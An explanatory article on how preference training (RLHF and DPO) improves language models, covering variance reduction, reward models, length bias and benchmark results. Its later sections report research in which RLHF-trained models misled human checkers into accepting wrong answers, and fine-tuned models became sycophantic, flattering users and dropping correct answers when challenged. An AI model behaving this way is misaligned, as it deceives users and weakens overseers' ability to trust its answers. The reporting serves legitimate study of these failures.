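# Why preference feedback improves language models: variance reduction and the other mechanisms

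## How preference training works, and three meanings of variance reduction

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers then adjust the model to write answers of the preferred kind more often. The method is older than chat assistants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces its rise to work on simulated robots and Atari games, where human judgements were used because no score had been supplied. It was later applied to language models, and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early example.

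Judges usually prefer a model that has gone through preference training to one that has only learned to imitate good answers. The reason is less clear. A common explanation is that comparisons reduce variance, but people use that phrase for three different things, and only some of them could explain a lasting gain. We need the formulas to tell them apart.

### Learning by imitation

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user wants. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an "objective mismatch", because the training objective concerns the statistics of language while the user has some other goal.

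The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts $x$ with example answers $y$ and train the model further to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss is low when the model assigns the example answers high probability. Since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, SFT is the same next-token training as before, on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

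*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the person giving feedback preferred that answer. In all the formulas here, $a$ is the Ramaphosa answer and $b$ is the Zuma answer.

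For simplicity, suppose a model can give only these two answers. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of strings, and all the numbers below are invented. Suppose also that the example answers come from web pages of various ages, so that 40% of them give $a$ and 60% give $b$. A model that gives $a$ a probability of 0.4 has a loss of $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ on each example of $a$ and 0.51 on each example of $b$, which averages to 0.67. No other probability gives a lower average loss. A model that names Ramaphosa nine times in ten has an average loss of 1.42, more than twice as high, although any user would prefer it.

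The general reason is that minimising this kind of loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model distribution, as Chaudhari and colleagues show for pretraining. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So imitation trains the model to reproduce whatever mixture of answers the examples contain.

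Liu and colleagues list further limits of SFT. Good example answers are expensive to write. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer. People also often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

### Comparisons and the reward model

That last observation is the practical case for collecting comparisons. In the standard pipeline the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. (Labellers could also mark single answers as good or bad, a form of feedback that Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) analyse in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*.) To turn the marks into something a training algorithm can use, developers need a statistical model of how people choose. Nearly everyone starts from the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that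 each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and that only the gap between two scores matters:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number, here the gap between the two answers' scores, into a probability. A gap of zero becomes 0.5, a large positive gap comes close to 1, and a large negative gap comes close to 0. If the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82. This means that about 82 out of 100 labellers would prefer the Ramaphosa answer. The model treats the other 18 as noise, perhaps from labellers whose own knowledge is out of date or who like short answers.

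Nobody observes the scores, so developers fit a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that gives each answer a number. They choose its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser. With the scores above, a label for Ramaphosa costs 0.20 and a label for Zuma costs 1.70. In practice the reward model is usually a copy of the language model, in which a layer that outputs one number replaces the layer that outputs token probabilities. If one holds the rest of the network fixed and trains only that layer, as Liu and colleagues point out, the whole exercise comes down to a logistic regression on the difference between the internal representations of the two answers.

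Adding ten to both scores, which makes them 12.0 and 10.5, doesn't change the preferences the formula predicts. Comparisons therefore determine the rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). This means comparisons alone can't show whether two answers are both excellent or both terrible.

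### Two ways to train on comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the reward model as a score to maximise. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves probability towards the answers with high scores. Left unchecked, this drifts towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. So the standard objective has a penalty:

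$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second penalizes the KL divergence of the trained model $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two distributions are in the opposite order from imitation, so the average is over what the trained model writes rather than over the data.

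In the South Africa case, the reference model gives $a$ (Ramaphosa) a probability of 0.4 and $b$ (Zuma) 0.6. Take $\beta = 1$. A model that stays at the reference has an average reward of 1.10 and no penalty. A model that always names Ramaphosa has a reward of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.92, so its total is 1.08, slightly worse than staying at the reference. The best model names Ramaphosa with a probability of about 0.75, for a total of 1.37. This is the optimum because subtracting each answer's share of the penalty from its reward gives $2.0 - \log(0.75/0.4)$ for Ramaphosa and $0.5 - \log(0.25/0.6)$ for Zuma, both about 1.37, so shifting probability in either direction gains nothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the same change is a tenth as large, and the best model names Ramaphosa practically every time.

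Developers cannot solve this by inspection for a real model. Because text consists of discrete tokens, they also cannot differentiate the reward through the sampled answer, so they use reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the RLHF objective for its best model and turned the solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the trained model makes it than the reference model does. The constant cancels in any comparison. Call the rest of the expression $s_\theta(y)$. The DPO loss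 is then the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$, averaged over the same comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Before training, the model equals the reference, both logs are zero, and the loss on the pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training raises the probability of Ramaphosa to 0.75, again with $\beta = 1$, the implied reward of $a$ is $\log(0.75/0.4) \approx 0.63$ and that of $b$ is $\log(0.25/0.6) \approx -0.88$. The gap is 1.5, and its sigmoid is 0.82. If 82 labellers in a hundred prefer Ramaphosa, the average DPO loss is lowest at this model. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same best model, at least when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the fit is perfect.

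Each DPO update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But a dataset often has only one label per pair, in which case it doesn't record the 82 to 18 split. If the only label favors Ramaphosa, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the probability of Zuma goes to zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

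### Three things that can vary

The first meaning of variance reduction is making an estimate more precise. If a developer repeatedly samples 100 of the web answers to estimate what share of them name Ramaphosa, the estimates scatter around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 10,000 answers per sample, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005. This scatter is called estimator variance, the amount by which an estimate would change if somebody drew the data again. It is related to Fisher information, which measures how much information one observation provides about an unknown parameter. If one observation carries information $I$, an unbiased estimate from $n$ observations has a variance of at least $1/(nI)$.

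Comparison labels can raise $I$, so that the same answers yield a more precise estimate, but only when the labels depend on the parameter being estimated. In the South Africa case, they would not help estimate the share of web pages that name Ramaphosa, because labellers favour him as the right answer however many pages name him. A theory in which preferences make an estimate more precise has to assume that one unknown quantity governs both what people write and what they prefer.

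Gradient variance arises later, during training. A model learns in small steps, and in RLHF the direction of each step depends on which answers the model happened to sample. We can describe the two-answer model by a single number, the log-odds of Ramaphosa, and ignore the KL penalty. The simplest rule multiplies the reward of the sampled answer by the slope of its log-probability. If Ramaphosa starts at probability 0.4, a sample of $a$ gives a step of $2.0 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, and a sample of $b$ gives $0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.2$, which is in the wrong direction. The average step is 0.36, in the right direction, but a single step can be far from that. This is partly because the rewards contain an arbitrary constant. If the Zuma answer had scored below zero, sampling it would also have given a step in the right direction. Rafailov and colleagues mention the usual precaution, which is to shift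 the rewards so that they average zero on each prompt. The shift makes the steps vary less and leaves their average at 0.36.

People also say that preference training reduces variance when they mean that the model's answers become more alike. A better name for this kind of variance is output spread. If the imitation model is asked the same question a hundred times, it names Ramaphosa about 40 times and Zuma about 60. After RLHF with $\beta = 1$, the split is 75 to 25, and with $\beta = 0.1$, nearly all the answers are the same. Rafailov and colleagues are referring to output spread when they write that the KL term preserves diversity and keeps the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Less spread does not necessarily mean better answers. A model that always says Zuma has no spread but is always wrong, while a model that goes from answering Ramaphosa 40% of the time to 60%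 is correct 20 percentage points more often with the same spread.

Estimator variance and gradient variance both concern how well training reaches a fixed target. More data reduces estimator variance, and more sampled answers per step reduce gradient variance, without changing the target. Output spread is a property of the trained model. Even with unlimited data and noise-free gradients, the imitation model would still name Zuma six times in ten, because six in ten web pages do. If preference-trained models give more uniform answers in an experiment, their output spread has fallen, but that isn't evidence of more precise estimation.

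### Missing the target, or having the wrong one

Statisticians split the error of an estimate into bias and variance. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the Ramaphosa answer that users would want, and $\hat p$ the probability that a model has after training on some finite dataset. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat p] - p^*\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat p).$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which comes from estimating the wrong quantity. The second is the variance, which comes from random sampling. Suppose users want the current president every time, so that $p^* = 1$. Imitating 100 web answers then gives a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.0024. With 10,000 answers, the variance drops to 0.000024, but the squared bias is still 0.36. Nearly all of the error is bias, which more data of the same kind doesn't reduce.

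Rafailov and colleagues make the same point with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. They add that a coding assistant should understand common mistakes but still write code like the rare good programmers in its training data. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, SFT copies behaviour that people approve of, whereas RLHF tries to infer the objective behind the approval and then optimises for it. This inference assumes that the objective takes the form of a numerical reward and that a neural network can approximate it.

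Preference training has its own bias. In the example, the best model for $\beta = 1$ names Ramaphosa only three times in four, so its squared bias is about 0.06, much lower than 0.36. The bias also depends on the labellers. If most of them had preferred the brisk, outdated answer, the same formulas would have moved the model towards Zuma.

Better examples could also solve this problem. If someone removed every page that names Zuma, the target of imitation would become 1 without any comparisons. But choosing which pages to remove requires a judgement of quality much like the one a labeller makes. A fair test should therefore compare the benefit of comparisons with that of more imitation data of the kind already available.

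If comparisons only reduced variance, enough imitation data would have the same effect. Estimator variance ordinarily falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving it is equivalent to doubling the number of example answers. The lead of preference-trained models should then shrink as the imitation data grows. Closing the gap might take more data than anyone can pay for, so a pure variance effect could still matter a good deal in practice. But a lead that persisted however much imitation data one added would need another source, most likely a different target. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) proved in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that comparisons can make estimates more precise, but wrote that this "does not fully explain" the large gains in language models. Their proofs cover simple cases such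 as the Gaussian distribution, and they do not claim that their estimator applies directly to training real language models.

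## How large the gains are, and how much of them is length and style

The first clear demonstration on language models came from summarising. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained SFT models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected tens of thousands of human comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model and trained with PPO. Labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For an SFT model ten times as large, the figure was only 43%.

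If a model imitated the Reddit authors perfectly, nobody could tell its summaries from theirs, and its win rate (the share of comparisons it wins) would be 50%. More imitation data can bring an SFT model up to that rate but not to 61%, unless developers also make it write only its most likely summaries. Length explains a small part of the RLHF models' lead over 50%. They wrote longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues controlled for this, the win rate of their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model fell by about five points, to roughly 65%.

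*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and compared model outputs. They preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

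The comparison between the small InstructGPT model and the large GPT-3 does little to isolate the effect of preference feedback, because InstructGPT had gone through SFT and then RLHF, while GPT-3 had gone through neither. Ouyang and colleagues also tested SFT models, which ranked between the two. RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team had to mix in pretraining updates to limit the drop.

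### Results stage by stage

Isolating the effect of preference training requires scores for the same model just before and just after it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison systematically with a 13-billion-parameter model. Good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to eight points but barely changed factual knowledge. The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO, which changed scores by at most 2.5 points in mathematics and about one point elsewhere.

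*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports similar figures for an 8-billion-parameter model. DPO raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a fixed baseline, from 12% to 34%. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0. Its score for recall of obscure facts stayed at 29.3, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 67.9 to 65.8.

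*Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) reports the most detailed recent scores before and after DPO, and was released with its models, data and intermediate versions. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison for a model specialised in European Portuguese, using tests in that language. Each cell below gives the score after SFT, then after DPO.

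| Test | *Olmo 3*, Instruct 7B | *Olmo 3*, Instruct 32B | Simplício and colleagues, AMALIA 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model judges chat answers) | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | – |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 | – |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | – | – | 58.8 → 52.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 51.0 → 69.3 | 69.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 → 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 | – |
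| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 | 55.4 → 58.8 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 56.7 → 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | – | – | 57.0 → 63.5 |

Chat quality, as rated by judges, improves most. Knowledge improves by two or three points. Mathematics and reasoning improve greatly in the Olmo models but get worse in AMALIA, so the abilities that preference training helps vary by model. Safety results vary too. DPO more than halved the share of harmful requests that got past AMALIA's safeguards, but the 32B Olmo model's safety score dropped from 92.1 to 88.9.

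Some of the differences in the table could be noise. The Olmo team ran its tests three times on each of 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 0.9 points on IFEval, 1.2 on an AlpacaEval test and 0.25 on MATH. The IFEval changes in the Olmo columns are therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the MATH changes are much larger than the noise. These figures include only the variation from retesting a finished model, and retraining it with a different random seed would add more.

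The gains also depend on how good the SFT model already is. The institute trained a second line of models, called Think, to write long chains of reasoning before answering. After SFT, the 32B Think model already scored 95.6 on MATH, and DPO raised that to 95.9. Its LiveCodeBench score still rose from 75.8 to 81.9, but its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

In some pipelines, preference training comes much later. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model that went through SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming, instruction following and tool use, before a final RLHF stage for open-ended answers. That last stage raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, another test judged by a model, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and its win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. On three tests of web search and difficult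 questions, which the preceding stage had targeted, one score went from 37.2 to 37.1, another fell from 54.0 to 51.4, and the third stayed at 51.1. Other training had already covered the checkable skills in this pipeline, and RLHF improved the model-judged win rates but little else that was reported.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

DPO gives a model additional training on new data, and some of the improvement might come from that alone. The extra compute is a less likely explanation than the new data. Simplício and colleagues report 76 hours of SFT and 12 hours of DPO on the same number of processors, so DPO took about 16% as much processor time as SFT.

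A more serious worry is that the preference data may have given the models new information. The AMALIA team used 478,000 preference pairs, many of them from public datasets or with preferred answers from stronger models. The Olmo team took many of its preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, a capable model from another developer, and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model in the same family. SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers might have improved the model too.

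The Olmo team ran that control on a development version of its 7B Think model, which averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9, with gains on seven tests, so the improvement did not come from the preferred answers alone. The team guesses that these answers were worse than the examples the model had already imitated, and became useful only when paired with much worse ones.

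This control rules out one simple explanation, but it doesn't compare preference training with the best available imitation training. A stricter control would spend the same budget on new examples as good as the original ones. The Olmo team also chose its learning rate and the number of preference pairs using scores on its development tests, which probably inflates the DPO stage's results a little. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the fourteen-point gain on MATH.

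### What people rewarded in PRISM-X

In most recent work the judge is a language model. *PRISM-X*, a large experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), used people instead. The participants came from PRISM, the dataset behind the South Africa example, for which 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated answers from 21 language models in 2023. In 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned, and each talked to four anonymous models side by side.

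The base model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pooled model was the base model after DPO on all the PRISM ratings. The personalised model also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth model was the base model with a written description of the participant in its prompt. Participants held four conversations with every model, about a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. Each time, they picked the best of four answers to the same opening message, chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

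The personalised model received 31.8% of the first choices, the pooled model 28.5%, the base model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. Random picking would have given each model 25%. After the full conversations, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the base model and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. They also said they would pay more for both. The advantage was no smaller on emotional wellbeing. Most of the personalised model's advantage came from preference training itself, since tailoring the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points.

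These margins are much smaller than those of 2022 because Meta had already put the base model through its own preference training. The experiment therefore measures what a further round with new human ratings adds. It also didn't include a model trained only to imitate the highest-rated PRISM answers, so it can't separate the effect of preferences from the effect of new data.

The first answers of the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Kirk and colleagues report a difference of 71 characters between the fine-tuned models and the other two taken together, but the difference from the base model alone is 49. The extra length appeared even though the original PRISM study had told its models to stay under 50 words to keep length from influencing the ratings.

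Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. At that rate, 49 extra characters multiply the odds by $1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$. The pooled model's odds of being chosen were 1.31 times the base model's, and the personalised model's were 1.46 times the base model's. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for odds, length would then account for about four-fifths of the pooled model's advantage and a little under three-fifths of the personalised model's. This calculation is rough, but Kirk and colleagues' regressions are consistent with it. When they included length, the pooled model's lead shrank greatly, while the personalised model kept a statistically significant lead in first choices, final rankings and ratings.

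A language model also graded every answer from 1 to 10 on four traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting the model as a friend) and 0.46 higher on specificity (giving concrete advice instead of platitudes). They were slightly less opinionated.

With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a participant's rating being 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much fine-tuning changed each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The fine-tuned models led the other two by about 6.9 points on average, so specificity would account for about a third of the lead, and sycophancy and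 relationship-seeking together for roughly a quarter. These are correlations, and people may have liked the sycophantic answers for some other reason. But the results suggest that participants rewarded both real helpfulness and ingratiation, and that preference training increased both.

### Correcting for length

Researchers suspected before PRISM-X that preference training mainly teaches models to write more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined RLHF on three preference datasets and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, the resulting models achieved most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over SFT on their evaluations. Either the reward models had learned little besides length, or the judges couldn't tell the two kinds of RLHF model apart, or both.

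The usual correction is statistical. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a model of the judge's choices that is close to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form it is

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\big(q + \phi\, g(\Delta) + h(x)\big),$$

where $q$ stands for the model's quality relative to the baseline, $g(\Delta)$ is a bounded function of the difference in length, $\phi$ is the weight the judge gives to it, and $h(x)$ adjusts for the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is what the formula predicts when the length term is zero. Suppose a model is no better than the baseline, so that $q = 0$, and ignore the prompt. If its longer answers contribute 0.8 through the length term, it wins 69% of comparisons, since $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. After the correction it wins 50%.

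When Dubois and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 to be concise or verbose, its ordinary win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, while its length-corrected win rate ranged from 42% to 52%. The AlpacaEval figures for Tulu 3 and the Olmo models already include this correction, so a doubled win rate is hard to explain by length alone.

Any correction for length removes credit for length even when an answer is longer because it contains something useful. It also doesn't adjust for other features of style, such as formatting or a confident tone, and the corrected win rate still measures what a judge likes.

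### Approval without correctness

RLHF can raise human approval without making answers more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check either a program written to a specification or an answer to a question about a long text. After RLHF, people judged the models' output correct more often, although the models did not solve more of the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

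Sycophancy causes a different kind of error. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them answered correctly, then objected with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that experts disagree. The 7B Olmo model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, although its scores on most tests had risen.

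Blank and colleagues found no evidence in the data that the labels had rewarded agreement, whereas participants in PRISM-X seem to have rewarded it. The preferred answers endorsed the user's view in 5.9% of cases and the rejected ones in 6.4%. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. The cause seems to be the models that wrote the pairs. Qwen3 32B gives way to objections about 22 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and a model trained to write like the larger one and unlike the smaller one apparently picks up this difference too. When the team swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

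SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase. In the official version of Tulu 3, whose pairs come from many models, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. The team trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured sycophancy only on questions of this type. Still, the result means that an increase in sycophancy after preference training doesn't prove that anyone rewarded it.

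### Tests with checkable answers

Preference training also raises scores on tests where approval plays no part, which is the main reply to these doubts. On MATH, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, so flattery doesn't help. Besides the gains on MATH, DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school maths competition, from 6.7 to 23.5, and the 32B model's from 12.7 to 35.2. Human taste didn't enter through the training data either, because the pairs in *Olmo 3* came from models, and the preferred answer was either the larger model's, by rule, or the one GPT-4.1 judged better.

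A model's correctness can improve while a judge's approval of its answers falls. After DPO, the Olmo team trained the 32B Instruct model further with reinforcement learning, largely on tasks with checkable answers. Its MATH score rose again, from 86.6 to 93.4, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 35.2 to 67.8, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8.

Length also affects scores on these tests, but for a different reason. A model that writes more can work through more steps, which helps it find the answer in mathematics. In a fifth of the Olmo pairs, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. To keep the Instruct models from becoming wordy, the team dropped chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. The models then wrote shorter answers, which the developers liked better, but scored lower on MATH and AIME. Subtracting the effect of length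 would therefore be a mistake here, though some of the gain may come from a habit of working things out at greater length.

Some of the gain may also come from recovering ability the model already had. The team started SFT for its Instruct models from the Think model, which had already learned to reason at length. At 7B, the Think model scored 94.4 on MATH after SFT, while the Instruct model, which had learned to answer briefly, scored 65.1. These scores aren't directly comparable because the two models write so differently. But DPO then raised the Instruct model's score to 79.6, and it may not have taught the model any new mathematics to do so.

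AMALIA shows that such gains are not automatic. In the version that initially worked best, Simplício and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from their own SFT model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. Overall performance improved, but mathematics and instruction following declined. The team suspected that the reward model favoured answers that did not follow the exact instructions. Adding pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models, along with other datasets, reversed the decline in instruction following, but the final model's mathematics score on GSM8K was still 52.4%, down from 58.8% before preference training.

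## How much a more precise estimate can explain

Some of the gains remain after correcting for length and style, possibly because comparisons make the developer's estimate more precise. Jourdan and colleagues studied this effect in a model simple enough to calculate its size. The effect is small for the noisy comparisons in their model, where labelling every pair of examples helps about as much as collecting 17% more pairs in the simplest case, and at most 25% more in any case.

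### One parameter behind both the writing and the preferences

Their model has $n$ pairs of samples, $(X_i, Y_i)$, all drawn independently from the same distribution $p_{\theta^*}$. The developer knows the form of the distribution, for example that it is Gaussian, but not its parameter $\theta^*$. A labeller then compares the samples in each pair. The label $Z_i$ is $+1$ if the labeller prefers $X_i$ and $-1$ if the labeller prefers $Y_i$.

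The labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the log-probability of a sample as its reward. The gap between the rewards of two samples is therefore

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_\theta(y),$$

and the labeller prefers $x$ with probability $\sigma(\ell_{\theta^*}(x,y))$. This simplifies to $p_{\theta^*}(x)/(p_{\theta^*}(x)+p_{\theta^*}(y))$, so the labeller picks each sample in proportion to how common it is. In the South Africa example, where 40% of web pages name Ramaphosa and 60% name Zuma, labellers of this kind would prefer the Ramaphosa answer only 40% of the time. That is a strange description of taste, but it makes the labels informative about the same unknown number as the samples.

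The developer can estimate $\theta^*$ in two ways. The samples-only estimate ignores the labels and minimises

$$L_{\text{SO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\log p_\theta(X_i) + \log p_\theta(Y_i)\big].$$

This is the SFT loss without prompts. The preference-based estimate minimises the same loss plus a term for the labels:

$$L_{\text{SP}}(\theta) = L_{\text{SO}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(Z_i\,\ell_\theta(X_i,Y_i)\big).$$

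The added term is the reward-model loss with $\log p_\theta$ as the reward. It equals the DPO loss when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. The estimates with and without this term are both maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning that they choose the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. They differ only in whether the data include the labels.

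### What one label adds

With enough data, the variance of a maximum-likelihood estimate is close to the inverse of the total Fisher information. Comparing the two estimates therefore comes down to how much information a label adds to the pair it belongs to. Lemma 3.1 of the paper gives the total for one labelled pair:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{I}_{\text{samples}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(-\ell)\,\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top\big].$$

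Here $\ell$ is short for $\ell_{\theta^*}(X,Y)$, and $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient, which measures how fast the gap changes as the parameter changes. With a single parameter, $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$ is the square of the derivative.

The formula follows from the definition of Fisher information as the average square of the slope of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of a labelled pair is a sum of one part for the samples and one for the label. The slope of the label's part is $Z\sigma(-Z\ell)\nabla\ell$. For any given pair this averages to zero over the two possible labels, so squaring the whole slope leaves no cross term on average. The average of its own square is

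$$\big[\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(-\ell)^2 + \sigma(-\ell)\,\sigma(\ell)^2\big]\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top = \sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(-\ell)\,\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top,$$

because the two sigmoids sum to one.

The factor $\sigma(\ell)\sigma(-\ell)$ measures how unpredictable the label is. It equals 0.25 when the two samples are equally good, about 0.15 when the gap is 1.5, and less than 0.01 when the gap is 5. If a labeller almost always prefers one of the two samples, seeing that preference again adds little information. The other factor measures how much the odds depend on the parameter. A comparison is therefore useful when its label is hard to predict and its odds would change noticeably if $\theta$ were different.

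The same factor appears in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026), which studies how to estimate the gap between two options from repeated comparisons. As the gap $\ell$ grows, the information in one comparison falls roughly as $e^{-|\ell|}$. Estimating a gap of 1.5 to within about one unit takes roughly seven comparisons, while estimating a gap of 5 to the same precision takes about 150.

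The additional term in Lemma 3.1 can't be negative, so the labels never increase the large-sample variance. Jourdan and colleagues prove this for vectors of parameters as well as for single numbers, under technical conditions on the distribution and the preferences. How much of the gains in language models this can explain depends on the size of the term.

### The Gaussian case

Take numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre $\theta^*$. The reward gap becomes

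$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = (x-y)\Big(\theta - \frac{x+y}{2}\Big).$$

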